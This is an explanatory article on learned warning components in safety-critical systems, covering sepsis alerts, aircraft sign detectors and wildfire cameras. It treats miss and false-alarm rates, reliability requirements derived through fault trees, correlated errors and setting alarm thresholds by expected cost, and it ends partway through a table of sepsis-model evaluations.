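# AI Warning and Advice Components in Safety-Critical Systems: Error Rates, Reliability and Fail-Safe Design

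## Warning components that work by probability, and why one failure can outweigh a good average

A warning component is the part of a safety system that determines from measurements whether to raise an alarm. Smoke detectors, aircraft, hospital wards and power stations all contain them. In the traditional design, an engineer writes the rule for the alarm, such as sounding a bell when the temperature passes a fixed value. Developers of a learned component instead train a statistical model on past examples, and the component's behaviour comes from those data. Its output is usually a numerical score that rises as danger looks more likely. Most learned warning components serve as decision support, meaning that they warn or advise a person, who then decides what to do.

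A score can be wrong on any single occasion, however good the model is on average. This hardly matters for a film recommendation, but where one wrong or missing warning can cause irreversible harm, a designer has to ask whether being right 9,999 times in 10,000 is good enough.

### From sensor to decision

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, responds best to early treatment, so many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets, staff receive an alert and decide whether to order tests or start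 antibiotics. The same threshold can catch a different share of septic patients at each health system. To catch 60% of them, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37.

Learned components are newer in the cockpit. Europe's aviation regulator had still not finalised its first proposed AI rules in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). In 2025 AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, described one such product, PilotEye, which was then going through certification and uses cameras to alert pilots to birds, gliders and parachutes.

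A design study is more useful for the inner steps. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an alert for taxiing aircraft. A neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. The software pools 12 images and confirms a sign only if enough of them contain a detection. A warning then appears in the cockpit and the pilot brakes. At the assumed top speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 under full braking. If the system must respond to a sign from 85 metres away, that leaves a little over one second for the images.

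The control-room example comes from California, where more than a thousand cameras film the landscape for signs of wildfire. When the software detects possible smoke, firefighters receive an estimated location and a percentage of certainty, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *AI Fire-Detection Tool Honored with “Innovations in Networking” Award by CENIC*. Crews respond once trained watchstanders have confirmed the incident. All 21 dispatch centres of the state fire agency, Cal Fire, use the system. Such a percentage helps a dispatcher only if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the alerts marked 80% should turn out to be fires.

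### Four outcomes

Each judgement by such a component has one of four outcomes. A hit is an alarm when danger is present. The Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026) describes one from March 2026, when software flagged what looked like smoke in an Arizona forest, analysts ruled out cloud and dust, and crews held what became the Diamond Fire to under 7 acres. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no danger. In KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026), the head of Pano AI, which sells wildfire-detection cameras, recalled one in which the apparent smoke came from a snow blower on a Colorado mountain. A miss is a failure to raise an alarm when danger is present, and a correct silence is the absence of an alarm when there is no danger.

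Misses are reported far less often than hits. Cal Fire told KBIA that in 2025 its cameras detected 915 fires before any member of the public called. This is good evidence that the cameras help, but it doesn't give a miss rate, which would require counting the fires that were within view of a camera but triggered no alert.

The hospital study did count both. For every 10,000 patient stays at Michigan, its published rates work out roughly as follows.

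| | Sepsis present (410 stays) | Sepsis absent (9,590 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 246 hits | 1,630 false alarms |
| Silence | 164 misses | 7,960 correct silences |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which the danger is present, is 4.1%. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is 246 out of 1,876, or 13%. Across the four health systems it ranged from 13% to 26%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the model is right in about 82% of these stays, while a device that never sounded would be right in 96% and would miss every patient with sepsis.

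As a danger becomes rarer, a smaller share of alarms are true, even if the model stays just as good. Many of the worst dangers occur in one case in 10,000 or fewer. If sepsis were that rare, at one stay in 10,000, and the Michigan model could still tell patients with sepsis from those without it equally well, the false alarms would stay near 1,700 and about one alarm in 2,800 would be true.

The figures also depend on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate test of the same product, found a positive predictive value of 14.5% when each hospital stay counted as one case. When each score counted as one case, the value fell to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

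Engineers who build protection systems also use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a component fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed (a "demand"). If the dangerous event creates the demand, the component fails by giving no warning, so the probability of failure on demand is the share of dangerous events it misses. For the Michigan model this is 0.4, but that figure is too low. Without a blood count, the model has no usable score in a patient's first hour, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that gap, who made up 30% of Michigan's septic cases. With those patients included, the alarm came in time for about 42% of septic cases.

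*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had a required failure probability of 1 in 10,000 demands, and that the regulator eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. The ward can tolerate a much higher failure probability because doctors and nurses are also watching the patients.

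### Fixed errors, random demands

Two identical pumps can be given a failure probability because their bearings wear out at different times. Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults are present from the beginning and throughout the system's life, so in one sense a program is just correct or incorrect. The same is true of a trained model that no longer learns in use. Pai calls such a model deterministic because an identical input always produces an identical output, right or wrong. Engineers call failures of this type systematic, to distinguish them from the random failures of worn or broken hardware.

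People took time to accept that a probability could apply to systematic failures. One pioneer quoted in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) remembered contractors insisting that their software did not fail.

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that systematic failures are just as random as conventional ones. They consider all the demands that the component could ever face. It answers some of them wrongly, and these form its failure set, which stays fixed until somebody changes the software. But nobody can know in advance which demand will come next. Each possible demand has some chance of occurring, and the probability of failure on demand is the sum of those chances over the failure set.

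Suppose the runway-sign detector fails only when low sun falls on a dirty sign, and that this happens on 1 in 10,000 approaches to a sign at one airport and 1 in 1,000 at another (the numbers are invented). The same model is then ten times as likely to fail at the second airport. A reliability figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the operating conditions, the range and frequency of situations in which people will use the component. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates two sources of doubt in such a figure, the assessor's uncertainty about which inputs trigger failures and about which inputs will occur.

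Counting known faults does not remove either doubt. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average only once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

The failure set of a learned component is especially hard to describe because the model contains no written rule that an engineer could check for errors. Large language models can also produce different answers to the same question on different runs. In Zhao's view, this makes the modelling harder but does not change what reliability means.

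### The one-failure asymmetry

"One-failure asymmetry" is a convenient label, not an established technical term, for two facts: many correct outputs cannot make up for one irreversible failure, and one failure counts against a reliability claim far more than one success counts for it. The first is about consequences and the second is about evidence, and they call for different remedies.

Consequences come first, since they decide how much the rest matters. If each demand carries the same failure probability p, and demands are independent of one another, then the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

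P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Butler and Finelli use this formula for life-critical software and count the system as failed after a single failure. An error probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand is excellent by most standards. But if staff consult a component ten times a day, a year brings 3,650 demands, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999^3650, or about 31%. Over ten years, with 36,500 demands and the same error probability for each, the chance rises to 97%.

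If one such error is fatal, the component is unacceptable despite its 99.99% accuracy. The chance of a fatal error within the first year is 31%, and the chance of avoiding one for ten years is only about 3%. The thousands of correct answers before the error do not reduce the harm, and there may be no survivors to benefit from later ones.

The same component may be usable if a person or a second device catches its errors in time. If 99 errors out of 100 are stopped, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 1 in a million per demand, which gives 0.4% in a year and 3.6% in ten. The snow blower in Colorado did no damage because a human at Pano AI reviews every alert before it goes out. The safety assessment behind Pai's taxiing example likewise rates the loss of the alert as only "minor" because the pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, and the alert is an extra layer for a distracted crew.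 The calculation assumes that the checker is no more likely to slip in the cases where the component does, and this assumption often fails. Catching an error also helps only if there is a safe state, a condition that the system can enter after a failure without causing serious harm.

The formula may be inaccurate because it assumes that p is constant over time, as Butler and Finelli note, and that errors are independent. Independence is plausible for a reactor protection system, where successive demands may be months apart, as Littlewood and colleagues observe. It is much less plausible for a camera that sends nearly the same picture several times a second. If errors arrive in runs of ten, the yearly average can stay the same while the chance of seeing any error drops from 31% to about 4%, but when errors do occur, the component gives ten wrong answers in a row.

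A success shows only that the program handles that particular demand, whereas a failure shows that there is at least one demand it doesn't handle. Littlewood and colleagues point out that once a program has failed on an input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault.

If an optimistic assessor believes that a component fails once in 10,000 demands and a pessimistic one believes that it fails once in 1,000, each success shifts the odds in the optimist's favour by only about 0.09%, because success is almost equally likely under both estimates (0.9999 against 0.999). A failure is ten times as likely if the pessimist is right, so it shifts the odds tenfold the other way. It then takes about 2,560 further successes to return the odds to where they started. A single failure disproves only the claim that the component never fails, but it greatly weakens a claim of 1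 in 10,000. Methods for estimating reliability from tests and operation address how many successes a given claim needs, and the number is often discouragingly high.

Averages are still useful when each failure does limited harm. A missed case of sepsis harms one patient, whom clinicians were also watching, so a hospital can sensibly ask whether fewer patients die with the alarm than without it. But where one failure would do more harm than any number of successes could offset, a component can have an impressive average and still be far from good enough. Littlewood and colleagues cite the civil aviation rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected even once in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type, which engineers usually translate as a probability of one in a billion per hour.

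Designers and assessors of such a component first turn the hazard into a numerical requirement. They then choose the alarm threshold, measure how people respond, and estimate reliability from tests and operation. Finally, they address the fallback for when the component fails, redundant channels, and approval and monitoring in service. Each step is especially hard in missile early warning, where a false alarm and a missed attack can both be catastrophic.

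## Turning a hazard into a numerical requirement

To set a numerical requirement, the designer starts from the harm and works down to the model. The designer lists the ways the warning can go wrong, judges how bad each would be, sets a tolerable probability for each and divides that probability among the parts of the system. The designer needs these results to judge whether a model may, for example, miss one image in ten. Aviation has written guidance for most of these steps, so most examples here come from aircraft.

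### Five ways for a warning to fail

Misses and false alarms are the obvious failures. A warning can also come too late, mislead people about the danger, or never come because the equipment has broken down unnoticed. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, uses the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

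For the cockpit alert that Pai analyses, which warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs, a list might look like this:

| Failure | What happens | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The system is working but does not recognise the sign | A distracted crew enters a one-way taxiway against the traffic, or rolls onto a road |
| Silently absent | The camera has failed and nobody knows | The same, at every sign until someone finds the fault |
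| Late | The alert sounds with too little distance left to stop | The aircraft passes the sign while braking |
| False | The alert sounds with no sign ahead | The crew brakes for nothing and learns to ignore the alert |
| Misleading | The alert points to the wrong taxiway | The crew turns into the restricted area |

When a warning doesn't appear, a pilot can't tell whether the alerting function has failed or a working system has missed something. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) contains the original hazard analysis of this system. According to Pai, it treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, although an alert can be missing while every part of the system is working. The two problems need different remedies, because a self-test can detect a dead camera but not the network's failure to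 recognise a sign.

The requirement needs a deadline because warnings can arrive late. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes software that warns vehicles of roadworks ahead. Its warnings were early or late by 2.7 seconds on average, with a median of 1.3 seconds. A taxiing aircraft at 30 knots covers about 42 metres in 2.7 seconds, and Pai's detector has only a little over one second to find the sign. The simplest solution is to count every alert after the deadline as a miss.

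To trace a failure to its harm, the assessor asks what would happen next and who could still prevent it. The sign alert's "minor" rating therefore depends on how pilots use the alert. If they came to rely on it and stopped looking for signs, the same miss would be more serious.

### From severity to a tolerable probability

The FAA sorts failures by the severity of their effects and gives each class a ceiling. In this notation, 10^-5 means 1 in 100,000.

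| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

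The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough budget that British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which left 10^-7 per flight hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, 10^-9. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but it treats the figures as aids to judgement, not as goals for the accident rate. The assumptions behind 10^-9 may not suit a hospital or power station that adopts it.

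For the most severe hazards, the FAA requires both a low probability and a design in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If one miss by a learned component could destroy the aircraft, the designer should add another barrier before arguing about the component's error rate.

The ceiling applies to the harm, and a missing warning does harm only if the danger arises. For a miss, the calculation is therefore:

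probability of harm = probability that the danger arises × probability that the warning fails × probability that nobody else catches it

The middle term is the probability of failure on demand. Suppose that every unwarned stall is fatal and that the designer will accept one such accident per billion flights. The FAA lists two figures for how often a flight needs a stall warning: 1 flight in 100, from observation in service, and 4 in a million, from a separate study. At the first rate, the warning may fail on at most 1 demand in 10 million; at the second, it may fail on 1 in 4,000. The requirement differs by a factor of 2,500 because of the demand rate alone, since the hazard and the accepted risk are the same.

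Multiplying the terms is valid only if they are independent or if each probability accounts for the others. Fog, for example, makes a crew more likely to need the sign alert and the camera more likely to miss the sign.

### Dividing the budget with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes branching below. If any one cause is enough, the branches meet in an OR gate, and their probabilities can be added when they are small. If several causes must occur together, the branches meet in an AND gate, and their probabilities are multiplied if the causes are independent.

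The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert. The cockpit display may malfunction, other hardware may break, or the controller may pass on a wrong output from the sign detector, which can confirm a sign that isn't there or miss one that is. The system is a single chain from camera to cockpit, so any one of these failures causes the top event, and their combined probability must stay within the limit set for it. Dmitriev and colleagues allotted 4 × 10^-4 per flight to signs the detector misses. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which gives a target of 2 × 10^-4 per sign.

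The FAA works through an example of an AND gate in which a catastrophe requires both a failure during the flight and an existing hidden fault. The failure during the flight has a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7. The hidden fault arises at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and can persist for 1,000 hours between checks, so its probability is 4 × 10^-3. The combined probability is 10^-9, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures, but the design is still unacceptable because the FAA also limits the probability of the hidden fault to 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would satisfy that limit. A warning function that has failed unnoticed is a hidden fault of this type, and its share of the probability budget grows with the interval between checks.

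### Numbers for hardware, rigour for software

Traditionally, these trees include numbers only for hardware failures. Pai explains that standard practice leaves out errors in conventional software. Developers instead build the software to a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously they must specify, review and test it. The level is higher when a failure would have worse effects. Software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, so the aim is to find and remove them before anyone flies. Complex systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as evidence.

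Learned components do not fit this division well because nobody expects to remove all their errors. Even if a team collects its data carefully, trains the network correctly and documents everything, the network will still misread some signs. The design therefore includes an error rate from the start, and someone has to decide how high it may be.

The proposals therefore combine both approaches. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) assigns a learned runway detector both a development level and a failure probability. It classifies the failure "runway not detected" as major and limits its probability to 10^-4 per approach. In its 2024 guidance, the European regulator EASA asks developers to put margins on the model's measured performance, convert the result into a failure probability, and work out how later processing changes that probability.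 EASA (2026) has since released a broader version for comment.

A numerical requirement cannot replace rigorous assurance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that good results on a finite test set may be weak evidence of how a model will perform on inputs outside it. It is hard to tell from test data alone whether a model has learned what a runway looks like or relies on a coincidence in the images.

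### From missed signs to missed images

Pai starts from the target of at most 2 × 10^-4 missed signs per taxi operation and asks how often the neural network may miss a sign in a single image. The software confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, so the system fails when 7 or more are misses. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

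P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k = 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to miss k of the 12 images. With p = 0.1, the sum is about 5 × 10^-5, a quarter of the target. On these assumptions, a system whose network misses 1 image in 10 will miss about 1 sign in 20,000. The sum reaches the target at p ≈ 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves a margin.

Testers then have to measure p closely enough. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to stray from the true one:

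number of samples ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable measurement error, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half of the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001, which requires 26,393 independent samples. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of errors, and Pai notes that other methods may need less data. The usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 samples. With either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples.

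The calculation covers only signs that are present. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The cost becomes visible if the network also reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none (an invented figure), with the software judging a new set of 12 images about every 1.2 seconds:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Average taxiing time between false alerts |
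|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 0.124 | 37 minutes |
| 7 | 0.08 | 6.6 hours |

Requiring fewer detections lets a weaker network meet the target for misses, but it gives the crew more false alerts. The right row depends on the consequences of each type of error, which have to be weighed when choosing the alarm threshold. Dmitriev and colleagues had required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, using a different approximation. Pai's formula gives about 4 × 10^-4 for that combination, twice the target.

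### When one sign spoils all 12 images

The weak point is the assumption that misses in successive images are independent, because those images show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. Suppose that 1 sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. The system then misses at least 1 sign in 1,000, five times the target, however well it handles the others. The test of single images would hardly reveal the problem, because the average miss rate would rise only from 10% to 10.09%.

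The system can far exceed its target miss rate even if no sign is completely unreadable. If low sun raises the miss rate to 50% for 2% of signs, and the rate for the rest is just over 9%, the average is still exactly 10%. But the system misses almost 8 signs in 1,000, about 39 times the target.

Pai admits that the independence assumption is false, because the images form a correlated series and a network with no memory gives correlated answers to them. Pai defends using the formula only to set the requirements. Testers must verify the finished system on real, dependent images and may not use the formula as evidence that it meets the target. Pai adds that a detector with random errors falls between a perfect one and one that is consistently wrong, and that the requirements meet the target by construction.

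This is a good defence of the requirement on missed signs, because if testers run the complete system past enough real signs and count the misses, the count already includes any dependence between errors on different images. It doesn't work well for the requirement on single images, which meets the target "by construction" only if those errors are independent. A supplier could deliver a network that satisfies the limit of 0.1 and still leave the aircraft with five or 39 times the permitted risk. In the worst case, the network would miss every image of 1 sign in 10, so the rate of missed signs would be 500 times the target.

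Measurements from other vision systems suggest that the dependence can be strong. *ERA* (2026) examines a robot that estimates its distance to objects from camera images. For views taken 18 to 50 centimetres apart, the errors had a correlation of 0.87, so averaging two views removed only 3% of the error, compared with 29% if the errors had been independent. Pai's aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between images, so its errors may be less alike, but faded paint would still be present in every image. In *TRIM* (2026), a runtime monitor checks for mistakes by an object detector. When the monitor was set to catch 95% of them, using eight frames instead of one reduced its false alarm rate only from 83% to 77%.

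Researchers handle this in several ways. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to persist from one moment to the next, so a car the detector has just missed is more likely to be missed again. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states the hazard as a run of misses. In its scenario of a stopped car ahead, 9 consecutive misses make the software lose track of the car and 5 more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred in 10% of images, the chance of missing the car in any given 14 images in a row would be 10^-14. That figure is not credible, because a single badly lit car could cause all 14 misses.

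*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) comes closest to correcting the budget. It sets aside a separate share of the risk for situations in which the model can never detect the danger, and allows for correlation among the remaining observations. If this method is applied to the No Entry signs, scattered misses take up 5 × 10^-5 of the target, which leaves 1.5 × 10^-4 for unreadable signs, so at most about 1 sign in 6,700 can be unreadable. The test data must include many different signs, in different weather and light. At 12 images per sign, 26,393 images would come from about 2,200 encounters, far too few to check a limit of 1 in 6,700.

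### Why recall or F1 cannot be the requirement

Recall is the share of dangerous events that a model detects. Pai's requirement of 0.9 per image is a recall figure, and its meaning for safety depends on the rest of the calculation. With one image per sign, a recall of 0.9 would miss 1 sign in 10. With 12 independent images, it would miss 1 in 20,000, or about 1 in 950 if 1 sign in 1,000 is also unreadable. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a device that always sounds has perfect recall.

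Accuracy rewards silence when the danger is rare, as the sepsis figures showed. The F1 score avoids that trap by combining recall with precision, another name for positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall are interchangeable in the F1 formula. A detector with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.80 has an F1 of 0.885, and so does one with those values swapped, although the second misses 20 times as many dangerous events. None of these scores reflects whether the warning came in time, whether several misses occurred in a row, or how much harm each miss did. They are useful for comparing models during development, and a requirement can include them once someone has derived their limits from the hazard.

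### What a reviewer should look for

Most mistakes in such a derivation are in the steps between the numbers. A reviewer can begin with these:

- **A change of unit.** Pai halves a target because a flight passes two signs, which should give a limit per sign, but then applies it per taxi operation. If the whole flight must meet 2 × 10^-4, each sign gets 10^-4. A miss rate of 0.1 per image still passes, but the highest tolerable rate falls from 0.124 to about 0.111, and the same sampling rule asks for roughly 120,000 samples. The FAA also warns against averaging a risk over a whole flight when it exists only in one phase. On a four-hour flight, that would make a taxiing hazard look four times smaller.
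- **Untested credit for people.** The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew error, so it asks applicants to show that the crew will recognise the warning and can respond in time. A lower severity class loosens the requirement a hundredfold, so an assumption about attentive pilots can matter more than anything in the model.
- **Missing branches.** The tree should cover all five failures. Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, and it also assumes a working camera and a scene without similar-looking signs. Each omission needs its own analysis elsewhere.
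- **Limits that conflict.** Pai also limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which permits two misses but not three. Read as a limit on every set, it would fail a network with exactly the permitted miss rate of 0.1 in about 11% of sets, even with independent images.
- **Averages that hide bad conditions.** EASA asks developers to find the parts of the operating conditions in which errors cluster, and then to restrict use there or change the design. A detector that meets its target over a year may fail badly on winter afternoons.
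- **Assumptions that nobody will check again.** Two signs per flight, a top speed of 30 knots and a three-second reaction time are all inputs to the requirement. EASA wants developers to decide before approval which data to record in service, and which values would show that such assumptions no longer hold.

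## Setting the alarm threshold when errors have unequal costs

Lowering the alarm threshold lets the component catch more dangerous events but also causes more false alarms. A requirement that limits misses does not determine how many false alarms to accept. The standard way to choose a threshold is to compare the expected loss from sounding the alarm with the expected loss from staying silent.

### The expected-loss rule

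Suppose the probability of danger in a particular case is p. A miss costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_false, and correct decisions cost nothing. Silence is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × C_miss. An alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

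alarm when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) contains the same derivation, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with explaining the rule for machine learning. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is r times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r).

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Alarm threshold | Expected loss at the threshold |
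|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |

When a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising even if the probability of danger is only 0.2%, although 499 in 500 such alarms will be false. If a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as a miss, for instance because it triggers a drastic response to a minor danger, the component should raise an alarm only when the danger is almost certain.

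When both errors are catastrophic, as in missile early warning, the stakes are high even though the threshold is a moderate 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, silence is the better choice but still has an expected loss of 100. No threshold removes that loss, because a threshold only selects the smaller of two losses. Designers can reduce it by gathering better evidence, which moves p towards 0 or 1, or by making one of the errors less harmful, for example by ensuring that people can reverse the first response to an alarm.

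Correct decisions usually have costs too. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) accounts for them by using the cost of a miss minus the cost of a hit, and the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of a correct silence. If a miss costs 1,000 and a hit still costs 600 because treatment often fails, the first difference is 400. With a false alarm costing 1, using 400 instead of 1,000 raises the threshold from 0.001 to 0.0025.

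The rule also requires p to be a calibrated probability. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a screening example in which a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. Using this threshold instead of the default 0.5 cuts the expected cost by 17%. But if an overconfident model reports a true risk of 40% as 23%, the estimate falls below the threshold and the saving disappears.

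Many scores are not probabilities. For example, a score of 60 from the Epic sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). With such a score, developers can try every possible threshold on a separate set of labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

### The trade-off curve

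An assessor can compare thresholds using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall, or the hit rate, against the false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm) at every threshold. The curve runs from a threshold at which the alarm never sounds, so both rates are zero, to one at which it always sounds, so both are 100%.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that the best achievable trade-off depends on how much the scores of safe and dangerous cases overlap. Removing that overlap requires a better score rather than more test data. The area under the curve summarises the overlap as the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

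The area describes the whole curve, while a hospital has to operate at one point on it. In the three-hospital Tufts Medicine study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the area was 0.86 when each stay counted as one case, and sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, those two figures imply roughly the following choices:

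| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per true alarm | Best choice if a miss costs this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 11% | 5 | 15 |
| 20% | 25% | 9 | 33 |
| 10% | 40% | 13 | 65 |
| 5% | 55% | 17 | 113 |
| 1% | 79% | 23 | 321 |

The top row is close to the measured result, a false-alarm rate of 12.4% at a miss rate of 38%. The other rows are extrapolations, but they show how many more false alarms it takes to catch the last few cases. Cutting the miss rate from 38% to 1% would mean alarms for about four patients in five.

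The last column comes from the expected-loss rule, which also reveals assumptions about harm that people make without noticing. The Youden index, a popular default, selects the threshold with the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate. This threshold minimizes expected loss only if one miss is as harmful as N false alarms, where N is the number of safe cases for each dangerous one. N would be 29 at Tufts and 9,999 for a danger present in 1 case in 10,000, whatever the actual harm.

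*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) shows how much a poorly chosen threshold can cost, with the example of an inspection system that bases repair decisions on a voltage reading. The lowest expected cost was €1.4 million, at a threshold that differed from both the Youden point and the point nearest the ideal corner of the ROC plot. A threshold from earlier work cost €1.9 million with the same instrument.

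### When the danger is rare

Suppose a danger is present in 1 of 10,000 cases and a detector has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 1% each. Among a million cases, 100 are dangerous and 99 of them trigger an alarm. Of the 999,900 safe cases, 9,999 also trigger one. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1 in 100. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f:

positive predictive value = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

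Catching every dangerous case would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be true, there must be as many false alarms as hits, or 99 among the 999,900 safe cases. That requires cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

Showing that a detector achieves this takes a lot of data. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates how many normal cases a developer needs to set a threshold and claim, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate of at most f:

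number of cases ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For a rate of 1% the answer is 299 representative, independent cases. For 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives about 30,000.

An alarm with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. With 101 false alarms for each true one, the alarms as a group reduce the expected loss if a miss causes a greater loss than 101 false alarms. That may well be true if the response is to glance at a screen, but probably not if it is to evacuate a town. The calculation assigns the same loss to every false alarm, which overstates the alarms' value if staff begin to ignore them after seeing a hundred false ones.

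### Hospital sepsis alerts as a measured case

These trade-offs are well documented for the Epic sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

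The area under the curve was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to differing definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded alerts that came after treatment had begun. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but a warning is of little use after the doctor has acted. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies of the model and found an area under the curve of 0.65.

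Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in an emergency department, where the area under the curve was 0.77 for the old version and 0.90 for the new one. Three more evaluations followed in 2026.

| Where and when | Version | Hit rate | Positive predictive value | Patients flagged per true case |
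|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 2 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 2 | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Tufts Medicine, 2026 | 2, without local training | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

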